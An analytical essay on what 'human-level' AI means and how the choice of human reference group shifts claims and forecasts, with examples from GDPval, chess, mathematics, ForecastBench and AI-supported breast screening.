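On the scale used by Morris and colleagues, the median practitioner is at level 2, top experts are at levels 3 and 4, and level 5 is beyond the best human. When they first rated general systems, in September 2023, they put ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1.

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues include everyone who is literate and fluent in the language. This is a low standard, and the meaning of "Competent" varies by task. A Competent writer matches the middle of a group that includes most adults in Britain, very few of whom write for a living, while a Competent surgeon matches the middle of a small, highly trained profession.

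Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own rule of comparing AI with people who have the relevant skill. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But most people can't draw well, and DALL-E 2 often gave hands the wrong number of fingers.

GPT-4's level on the bar exam depends heavily on who counts as skilled. It was Expert compared with all February candidates, Competent compared with first-time candidates, and just short of Competent, at the 48th percentile, compared with only those who passed. The last group seems closest to what most people mean by skilled lawyers.

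Percentiles become harder to interpret when a rating covers many tasks, because the reference population changes with each task. A general system is Competent if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. The median tax accountant meets that standard in tax accounting but isn't in the comparison group for contract law or Finnish. A Competent AGI would therefore be ordinary in each field but cover more fields than any human. Morris and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, nevertheless say that Competent AGI (level 2) probably fits Legg's definition of AGI, which requires only what people can typically do. That is a much lower standard, since people can't typically draft a merger agreement.

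They also don't specify how many tasks count as "most". They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, and decline to fix a number such as 90%. Elsewhere they write that passing the majority of a future benchmark would be enough for practical purposes, and that a system can be denied the level if someone finds tasks that people can typically do and it can't. A system that reached the median on 85 of 100 tasks would pass by the majority rule and fail by a 90% rule. If nearly everyone can do one of the other 15, critics could also cite that task as proof that the system wasn't AGI. The levels are clear for single tasks, but they don't yet settle whether a general system has reached one.

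### Superhuman, efficient and optimal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, uses a scale that ranks an AI in a given domain against particular people rather than by percentile. These were originally the people who build or operate the AI, because the scale was meant to show when they could no longer anticipate or outplay it. At the lower levels, the AI is weaker than they are. A par-human AI wins some contests and loses others, as a home computer did in 1991 against a strong amateur chess player. A high-human AI performs as well as exceptionally able people.

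The upper rungs go beyond anything in the DeepMind ladder:

- A superhuman AI always wins.
- An efficient AI is one that people can't improve by giving it advice.
- A strongly superhuman AI is ahead by orders of magnitude, or wins in ways that people don't understand.
- An optimal AI plays perfectly, so that nothing could do better.

An AI can reach one of these levels without reaching the others. Chess programs were superhuman by about 2006, but for roughly another decade the best human-machine teams could still beat programs playing alone, because people could spot some of the programs' bad moves. The programs lost more heavily to these teams than "superhuman" would suggest, so they were not yet efficient. By around 2016 the human partner added little. But nobody has worked out perfect play for chess, so there is no proof that today's programs are optimal.

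A tic-tac-toe program can play optimally without being superhuman, because anyone can learn perfect play in an afternoon and then draw every game against it. Such a program is also efficient, since no advice could improve its play.

| Program | Superhuman | Efficient | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 2006 | yes | no | no |
| Chess, after about 2016 | yes | roughly | unproven |
| Tic-tac-toe | no | yes | yes |

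Efficiency is the most useful of these ideas for deciding whether to keep a person involved. If an AI is superhuman but not efficient, a good human partner still improves the result. Mollick mentions evidence that adding human judgment to an AI's diagnosis of complex diseases makes the diagnosis worse. This is consistent with an efficient AI, but it could also mean that the doctors had not learned when to overrule the AI.

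### Why "the best human" keeps moving

"Better than any human" is statistically the least stable standard, because how well the best member of a group performs depends on the size of the group.

If a skill is normally distributed and n people are drawn at random, the best of them scores below x only if all n do. The probability of this is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the share of the population below x. With 100 people, the probability is one half when Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/100) = 0.9931, which puts x at 2.46 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is slightly higher, at 2.51, because occasional outliers pull it up. The last column below converts the results to a test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

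| People searched | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | On the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 123 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 138 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 158 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 173 |
| 8 billion | about 6.4 | about 196 |

The level of the best person rises from one row to the next only because more people have been searched. A percentile doesn't rise with the size of the group. On a bell curve, the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean however many people take the test, and a larger sample only makes the estimate more accurate. Real skills need not follow a bell curve, and the gap between the median and the best varies widely from skill to skill, but the best of a larger group is still at least as good as the best of any smaller group within it.

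The strength of a claim that an AI beat every human tested therefore depends on how widely the testers searched for people. The best of ten people is on average at the 91st percentile of the population they came from, whatever the shape of the distribution. About ten people tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, so outplaying all of them would place an AI at roughly that percentile. In chess, millions of people have competed over more than a century, so beating the world champion is a much stronger result.

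Some human records also reflect luck, because a record is the best of many attempts by many people. ARC Prize stopped using the second-best player as its baseline because of this luck. It would be fair to compare the AI's best attempt with the human record, or its typical attempt with a champion's typical attempt, but people often compare an AI's typical attempt with the record.

### GDPval: models against working professionals

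The largest comparison with practising professionals is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and 44 occupations within them that have high total pay and mostly digital work, including lawyers, financial analysts, nurses and film editors. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the results come from a public subset of 220, five per occupation.

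People with at least four years in the occupation, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks from their own work. They also needed a record of promotion and professional recognition, and had to pass an interview and a quiz. A typical task takes someone with this background seven hours. In one task, an audio technician has to produce a one-page stage plan for a touring band that labels every microphone and monitor and includes matching lists of inputs and outputs.

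Graders from the same occupation then saw the request and reference files and ranked the unlabelled results. Each comparison took more than an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each result, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

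In the first results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders judged its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The October 2025 text of the paper called this "just over half", which Patwardhan and colleagues corrected in another version to "just under half". Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported these rates in April:

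| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

A rate of 84.9% means that graders preferred the professional's work outright in about 15% of comparisons. It doesn't put GPT-5.5 at the 85th percentile of professionals. A win rate against randomly chosen professionals would equal the model's average percentile if there were no ties and graders made no mistakes. Here, ties count in the model's favour, which inflates the figure, but the professionals were more accomplished than average, which lowers it. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time in the original study, and such noise tends to pull win rates towards one half. The best models of April 2026 were probably well above the median practitioner on tasks like these, but it is unclear whether they had reached the 90th percentile.

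The later scores may also depend less on human judges. Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, gave a figure of about 80% at a central bankers' forum in June and said that the grader can be a person or an automatic system, according to ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026). The automatic grader in the original study agreed with human experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other, but Patwardhan and colleagues did not consider it a full substitute for them.

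Later published comparisons left out the professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported results in July on GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the September announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval result in its tables. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by whom they beat. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 and rates the others relative to it. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, has 1866, which by the usual Elo formula means it would win about 82% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model. This is a sensible way to rank models that mostly beat people already, but no professional has a rating on the scale, so it can't show whether a model is at, above or far above human level.

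GDPval's tasks are also more self-contained than most work. The prompt contains all the necessary context, the model gets one attempt, and the tasks don't require phoning a client or using a company's own software. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, performance fell. Chatterji likewise said the 80% applies to selected white-collar tasks, not whole professions. Paid projects, where a client decides whether to accept the result, are a harder test.

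Results also varied with the type of file. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the time on plain text and GPT-5 won 22%, while Claude won 45% to 48% on spreadsheets, PDFs and slides. The low rates on plain text are surprising for language models. The variation may be partly because different occupations produce different types of file, but the overall rate was still a poor guide to any one kind of work.

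Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that GDPval's tasks predate capable AI agents and are now "woefully inadequate" for testing the best models. They also think it's a mistake to choose occupations by their share of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the very best work is worth paying for. Their benchmark covers 11 such fields, including chip design, quantitative trading and law. The best model scores 12%, and nearly every model scores zero on the finance and legal tasks.

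Kan and colleagues are right that GDPval has little room left to separate the leading models. But the 12% on GDPx doesn't contradict the 84.9% on GDPval. Kan and colleagues aimed for tasks that current models usually fail, and their headline score has no professional baseline. A median lawyer might also score zero on the legal tasks. GDPx is a criterion-referenced test of difficult work, so a model can score low on it and still be better than most practitioners at their everyday work.

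Business use of OpenAI's models offers at best a hint that GDPval is relevant. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compared 19 types of department and found that use of the company's most capable models tended to grow faster in those where GPT-5.6 had improved most on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, but with only 19 departments, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 15% of the time.

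### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI going beyond any human record, but the best-known contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad, can't show this because some people also get the maximum score. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had achieved perfect scores on that year's Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 contestants, who are the strongest school pupils each country can find, also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

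A perfect score beats 659 of 666 contestants, or 98.9%. If the contestants were the reference population, a perfect score would fall just short of the 99th percentile needed for "Exceptional", and no score could earn "Superhuman". The Olympiad result shows parity with the best young problem-solvers on problems that somebody has already solved.

Open problems have no such ceiling. In April OpenAI reported that an internal version of GPT-5.5 had found a new proof of a long-standing fact about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before some kind of order is certain to appear. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was a much more important problem, and generations of leading mathematicians had failed to prove it. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that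 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

Exceeding the human record on the Riemann hypothesis, as Alpöge and Claude did, is much stronger evidence than beating a panel of testers. The ablest people in the field had tried and failed for 167 years, so the bar was about as high as selecting from many people could make it.

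The system that did so included Alpöge, who guided the approach until late in the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In Yudkowsky's terms, the result is superhuman, but it doesn't show that Claude is efficient, since a person's advice may have been essential early on. A single success on one problem also doesn't show how often Claude solves open problems, or that it dominates mathematicians across every kind of proof.

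Mathematicians do more than prove theorems. They also decide which questions are worth asking, and Bernhard Riemann's contribution in 1859 was to pose the Riemann hypothesis. They also explain proofs so that others can use the ideas. The first version of the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis ran to 17 million lines. A version of 76,000 lines followed within five days, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A computer can certify either version without anyone understanding why the theorem is true.

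If the reference is the median mathematician, it would be unfair to fault Claude for never having posed a famous conjecture, because the median mathematician hasn't either. For that comparison, the gaps in the evidence concern more ordinary work. The median mathematician teaches, referees papers and spends years supervising students, often while working on a problem that may turn out to be a dead end. A university could reasonably assume that a person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could also referee a paper, but it would have to check this if Claude had produced the proof.

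## How wide the range of human ability is

After an AI matches the typical person at some task, it might overtake the best human within a month, or it might need another forty years. If the gap is usually about a month, forecasters don't need to specify which humans they mean, because every version of "human-level" will arrive at about the same time. If it is forty years, two people who agree completely about the pace of AI progress can still give dates decades apart because they mean different things by "human-level". The forum post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* argues that the width of the human range also matters for safety, because it affects how long people will have between AI that changes the economy and AI that could threaten human existence.

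### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known argument for a narrow range comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). Yudkowsky argues that people picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal only with other people. His own line starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein next to each other, and continues far to the right. He puts the two men together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps a few minor genetic "engine tweaks" in Einstein's case. Either man's brain differs far more from a chimpanzee's than from the other's. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

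The essay is about brain designs, but other writers have drawn conclusions from it about the timing of AI progress. Matthew Barnett explains in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* that if AI moves slowly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, people will have plenty of warning before it becomes very powerful, but that if the gap is tiny, AI will probably pass the human range soon after entering it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the same argument in *Superintelligence* (2014).

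To predict the dates of AI progress from the similarity of human brains, one has to assume that small differences in design take little engineering work to overcome. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, disputes this in *The range of human intelligence*. A brain-dead person often has much the same brain architecture as a healthy one, but it doesn't follow that raising an AI from the first person's level to the second's would be easy. This objection seems right, and it removes most of the argument's force as a forecast.

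*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence can only grow exponentially if minds can be ranked in a single order. Yudkowsky's diagram and Hofstadter's correction also need such an order. An AI that proves famous theorems but learns a new job badly has no obvious place in such an order, so it is safer to ask how wide the human range is for each task separately.

### How much people differ in what they produce

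People differ greatly in how well they do a single task. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, which found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Both examples compare people who had already chosen the field and were probably better at it than average. People with similar bodies can also perform very differently. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile.

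AI Impacts cautions that it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from general ability and how much from training or motivation. People would also vary even if intelligence were extremely hard to improve, because every generation brings new harmful mutations. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine often makes it work worse, but this doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a part would improve it. Shockley's tenfold gap therefore doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky is right, and neither does the similarity of human brains. How long machines have taken to get from beginner to champion is more direct evidence.

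### How long machines took to cross the range

Chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range, from 1957 to 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In 1957, a program played at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, above the human record of 2882. The crossing would shorten to 40 years if it ended in 1997, the date most people would have picked, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But winning one match doesn't show that a program is stronger overall. The start date is less certain than the end date because it comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find.

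Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, had even less evidence about the lower end of the human range. Early Go programs didn't play in human tournaments, so the claim that they had passed beginners by 1987 rests on informed guesses from a programmer and a Go wiki. At the upper end, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. The match was only three games, but a version from October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. By the usual rating arithmetic, the October version was better than Ke Jie if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against him.

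The date when AI finished crossing the human range in draughts is uncertain. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 before Tinsley withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. Chinook never beat Tinsley, so 1994 is at best the year AI matched the top human player.

AI crossed the range of human performance much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a test that allows five guesses at what a photograph shows. The "beginners" were five people, AI Impacts staff and their friends, with a median error rate of 19%. The trained human was the better of two annotators who had studied the categories, with an error rate of 5.1%.

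| Task | Start of the range | End of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, program at a beginner's rating | 2006, program above the human record | 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956, program shown on television | 1994, draws with the champion | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987, better than beginners | 2017, beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
| ImageNet | 2012, 15.3% error | 2015, 4.5% error | 3 |

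AI Impacts (2020) also gives about twenty years for the video game StarCraft, though only from beginner to high professional level.

The three years that programs took to cross the human range on ImageNet partly reflect who was in the comparison, so the case supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. The "best human" at labelling photographs was the better of two people, whereas the chess record is the best of millions of players. The lower end of the range depends just as much on who was chosen. The best of the five beginners had an error rate of 11%, which the 2012 program didn't match, so using that person as the beginner would have shortened the crossing further. AI Impacts also concedes that its best-documented cases are board games and may not be typical.

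The gap in ability between beginners and professionals can be wider than the gap between professionals and world champions. Scott Alexander recalls in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that, as late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional Go player in a fair game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Using "world champion" instead of "professional" as the reference level for Go would probably have moved a forecast by no more than six months, while using "beginner" would have moved it by decades.

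Alexander had once used that jump as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but he found Grace's longer histories "very convincing" against it. One of his explanations is that brains did not evolve for chess. He compares a weak player to a child who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks because her expensive gaming computer is locked to run only Minecraft. The worst humans might then play almost as badly as possible, which would widen the range of human ability. But Alexander also saw AI crossing the human range slowly in driving, which uses abilities that brains do have built in. In 2017, self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.

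A better explanation, which Alexander also considers, is that machines are far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so their overall result stays in the human range for a long time. This fits language models well. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, and he dates the village idiot level to OpenAI's 2024 models. The forecaster Robert de Neufville noted in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that by August 2026 models could solve important open problems in mathematics. Models therefore crossed the human range in mathematical proof quickly compared with any board game, but they may not have finished crossing it in learning a job over several months.

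### Narrow in which unit

The width of the human range depends on how it is measured, and no single measure is the correct one. On ImageNet, the trained annotator was right 94.9% of the time and the median beginner 81%, a gap of about 14 percentage points, but the beginner made nearly four times as many mistakes. In chess, 2,082 Elo points separate a beginner from the human record. Under the Elo formula, every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so the record holder would be the favourite by about 160,000 to one.

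The choice of unit doesn't affect the date when an AI overtook people. Rybka passed the best human rating in 2006 whether strength is stated in Elo points, odds or any other unit that puts players in the same order. The unit does matter when extending a trend into the future, because a line that is straight in one unit can be curved in another. The best unit for a forecast is therefore one in which AI has improved at a steady pace and people have also been measured.

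Elo ratings work well for comparing chess programs with human players. Programs gained about 43 points a year on average between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, with no obvious change of speed as they passed through and beyond the human range. Grace's chess history puts the average player at 1500 and professional level at 2200. At 43 points a year, programs reach the professional level about 16 years after the average one, so the date they reached "human level" depends on which reference is used.

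### ForecastBench: the public, the superforecasters and AI

Predicting world events is a current example. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has results for ordinary members of the public, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and AI. Each round has 250 "dataset" questions, such as whether an economic indicator will rise, and 250 "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The benchmark uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The benchmark adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions.

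*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The median public forecast, which had ranked second to the superforecasters a year earlier, had fallen to 22nd. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

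| Reference | Crossing projected in October 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Public median | Already passed | AI passed it between autumn 2024 and October 2025 |
| Superforecasters, dataset questions | June 2026 | AI matched them in May 2026 |
| Superforecasters, market questions | March 2026 | An AI system first ranked above them on 29 June 2026 |
| Superforecasters, all questions | November 2026 | Several systems statistically level by July 2026 |

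Going by these dates, switching the reference group from the public to superforecasters moved the date when AI passes it by nine to 21 months. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform that runs its own contest, projected a similar gap in February, with AI passing its user community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

"Statistically level" means only that a test found no significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the leading system, from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.41). The superforecasters also made their predictions in July 2024 and have not competed since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are racing against "a snapshot, not a live competitor". Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasting, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and planned a new human round for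 autumn 2026. The time gap matters because the newer models answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty.

Results from live competitions are similar. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, with humans third and fourth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is well within the noise. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. On the summer 2026 questions, the team of bots did about as well as the team of professionals, but four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

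The choice of AI also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. That lag is equivalent to a large part of the gap between the public and the superforecasters.

The gap between ordinary and expert forecasters depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. In October 2025, the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was 0.020 Brier points, or 8% of the difference between always guessing 50% and perfect foresight. But in a 2015 study described in Hindustan Times, superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away, a fivefold difference. The gap between people and AI is larger still in working time. De Neufville writes in Telling the Future that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. That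 would be a factor of 80 for a 40-hour week, though he works with a company that makes such systems.

Ranking forecasters by profit instead of accuracy can even change their order. A developer at the AI forecasting firm Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market, although the firm failed to make the top five in the Metaculus Cup. Profits depend heavily on luck and bet size, so they are a poor unit for forecasting when AI will reach a given level of accuracy.

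ForecastBench's published scale has a different fault: a forecaster's score can change without any new forecasts. Since March 2026 it has used an index on which higher is better. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI 75.8. By 11 August the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, according to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts. Their index fell because it includes the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen by 37%, so a trend line through the published numbers would wrongly suggest that the humans were getting worse.

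Dominus also calculated a more useful baseline. Forecasters see a recent market price with each market question, and one who copied it would score about 70.9. The superforecasters score 4.7 points above that baseline, and Cassi's system scores 5.7 above it. The AI's lead is about 1% of the full index but a fifth of the superforecasters' margin over the baseline.

### How far the reference moves a date

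The chess and forecasting cases follow the same rule. If AI improves steadily on a given scale, the time it takes to get from one human reference level to another is the gap between them divided by the rate of progress. In chess, a gap of 700 points at 43 points a year gave 16 years. On ForecastBench, a gap of 0.020 Brier points at 0.016 points a year gives 15 months.

Many forecasts state AI ability as the length of task that an AI can complete, measured in human working time. Suppose the target is a 40-hour task, and newcomers to a field take eight times as long as experts. An AI that can complete tasks that take experts 5 hours has already reached the target if length is measured in newcomers' time. If it is measured in experts' time, the AI needs three more doublings to get from 5 hours to 40. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, roughly the latest measured rate, that takes another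 10.8 months.

In general, let H₀ be the task length an AI can manage today in the faster group's hours, and let that length double every d months. After t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

The AI reaches a target of X hours when t = d × log₂(X/H₀). A group that takes k times as long would record every task as k times longer, so by its clock the AI starts from kH₀ and gets there when t = d × log₂(X/(kH₀)). Subtracting the second date from the first leaves

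shift = d × log₂(k)

The target X and the starting point H₀ both cancel out. The last column below uses a hypothetical slower pace.

| Slower group takes | Shift if d = 3.6 months | Shift if d = 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as long | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 5 times | 8.4 months | 28 months |
| 8 times | 10.8 months | 36 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 40 months |

At the current pace of AI progress, even a gap as large as the one Shockley found between researchers would shift the date when AI matches human ability by only a year. Faster progress can shorten the time AI takes to cross the human range even if that range hasn't shrunk since the days of chess programs.

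The formula assumes that d stays constant between the two dates. If progress speeds up, the shift is smaller. The formula also assumes that both groups do the same tasks to the same standard, and that the AI's required success rate is the same in both comparisons. The value of k can vary with task length, and newcomers may fall further behind on long projects. The right k is the one for tasks that take the slower group X hours, which may differ from the k researchers measured on short tests.

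None of this applies to a target defined by particular tasks. The date when an AI can audit a particular company's accounts is the same whether a trainee or a partner timed the audit. The formula also fails if the slower group can't finish the task. Someone with no training won't complete a difficult proof even in eighty times the expert's hours, so k has no value and the formula gives no date for the untrained person.

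## Existing services and organisations as the reference

When a woman goes for breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists look at her X-rays, and the clinic calls her back if they find something suspicious. An AI would improve her care only if it improved on that whole process, not just on a typical radiologist or the best one in the country. The existing arrangement, also called the institutional baseline, is the combination of people, tools and procedures that do a job now. Its performance can be better than any individual's, because colleagues catch each other's mistakes, or far worse than a competent individual's, because the waiting list is long or the town has no doctor.

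### The argument from real alternatives

The argument for using this reference is short:

1. Anyone deciding whether to use an AI is choosing between things that could really happen.
2. If they turn the AI down, whatever would otherwise do the job will do it.
3. They should therefore compare the AI with whatever would otherwise do the job.

The first premise has a well-known defence in economics. Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, attacked the practice of comparing an imperfect institution with an ideal and concluding from the gap that the institution is inefficient. Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach" and, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, accused Kenneth Arrow of taking it. The alternative was a "comparative institution approach", which compares real arrangements to find the one that would cope best with the problem.

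The passage, which Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz dissecting the nirvana viewpoint* (2021) quotes at length, lists three fallacies that the nirvana approach can lead to. Roughly, people assume that a new system would be better because the old one has faults, forget that the improvement has costs, or wish that people behaved differently. Critics and enthusiasts both commit these fallacies in arguments about AI. A critic who rejects a screening AI because it misses one cancer in five is comparing it with an ideal if the present service misses one in four. An enthusiast also relies on an ideal when comparing tired radiologists with an AI whose users always know when to overrule it.

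The second premise is weaker than the first, because the present service is rarely the only alternative. A hospital that turns down an AI could hire a third radiologist or buy better scanners. Demsetz's own test covers every real alternative, not only the status quo. An AI that beats the present service would therefore be an improvement, but it may not be the best use of the money.

The argument also applies only to decisions, such as choosing between suppliers. A philosopher who wants to know whether a machine can reason as people do has no particular reason to care how well existing services like the local hospital are run.

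### The best available human

Ethan Mollick's *The Best Available Human Standard* (One Useful Thing), written when GPT-4 was the leading model, proposed a related reference. The test is whether the best AI someone can get at a given time and place would do better than the best human "actually able to help in a particular situation".

One of Mollick's examples is starting a company. About a third of Americans had a business idea in the previous five years, but fewer than half of them researched it online. An experienced cofounder would be more help than GPT-4, but such people are hard to find, and the wrong one can damage the company. The other example is coaching. Teams that regularly review how a project went perform up to 25% better, but many teams rarely hold these reviews, or hold them only after something went wrong. Mollick wrote a prompt that makes GPT-4 lead such a review.

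Mollick's standard, the best available human, is one person, while the existing arrangement may be several people and a set of rules. His standard also depends on who is asking. The same AI can be above the reference for a student in a village without a physics teacher and below it for a student whose mother is a physicist. Mollick's standard is the better reference for a person deciding whether to use an AI for an immediate problem, and the existing arrangement is better for a health ministry choosing a service for a whole country.

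Mollick writes, "For many people, the Best Available Human is nobody". An AI then has to be better than no help at all, and it can fail this test because bad advice can be worse than none. Someone with chest pain who would have gone to hospital is worse off if a chatbot tells them to rest. "Nobody" is also seldom literally true, since most people can ask a relative or a pharmacist. Mollick himself did not think the AIs of the time could handle education, health care or mental health well or safely.

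### Breast screening in Sweden

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared an AI-supported service directly with the existing arrangement. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program called Transpara sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

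The counts of cancers, recalls and readings below come from an earlier report on the same trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
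| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared. AI-supported reading found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms.

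The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 12% lower with AI. The margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers had set out to show that the AI procedure was no more than 20% worse, and they narrowly succeeded.

The two sensitivities are also easy to misread, because they are shares of different totals. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the sensitivities are

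338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the totals are 420 and 355. Some of the difference may be chance. Most of the rest probably consists of cancers that doctors would find in the control group only at a later screening, or never. Finding a dangerous tumour two years early can save a life, but some tumours would never have caused harm, and finding those leads to pointless treatment. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and about half of the additional non-invasive ones were high-grade. This suggests that many were worth finding, though the trial can't establish how many.

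The trial compared two whole procedures, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so "AI beats radiologists" would be a poor summary. The improvement could have come from the highlighting, the sorting, or radiologists concentrating harder on the cases the program had marked as risky.

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023) shows how much this distinction matters. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues ran the same version of Transpara on 257,671 old mammograms from the Danish service, where two radiologists read each image separately and a third settles disagreements. The first reader alone found 63.7% of cancers, and the full procedure found 73.9%. Elhakim and colleagues tested the program both alone and in place of the first reader, with its threshold set to match the first reader's specificity.

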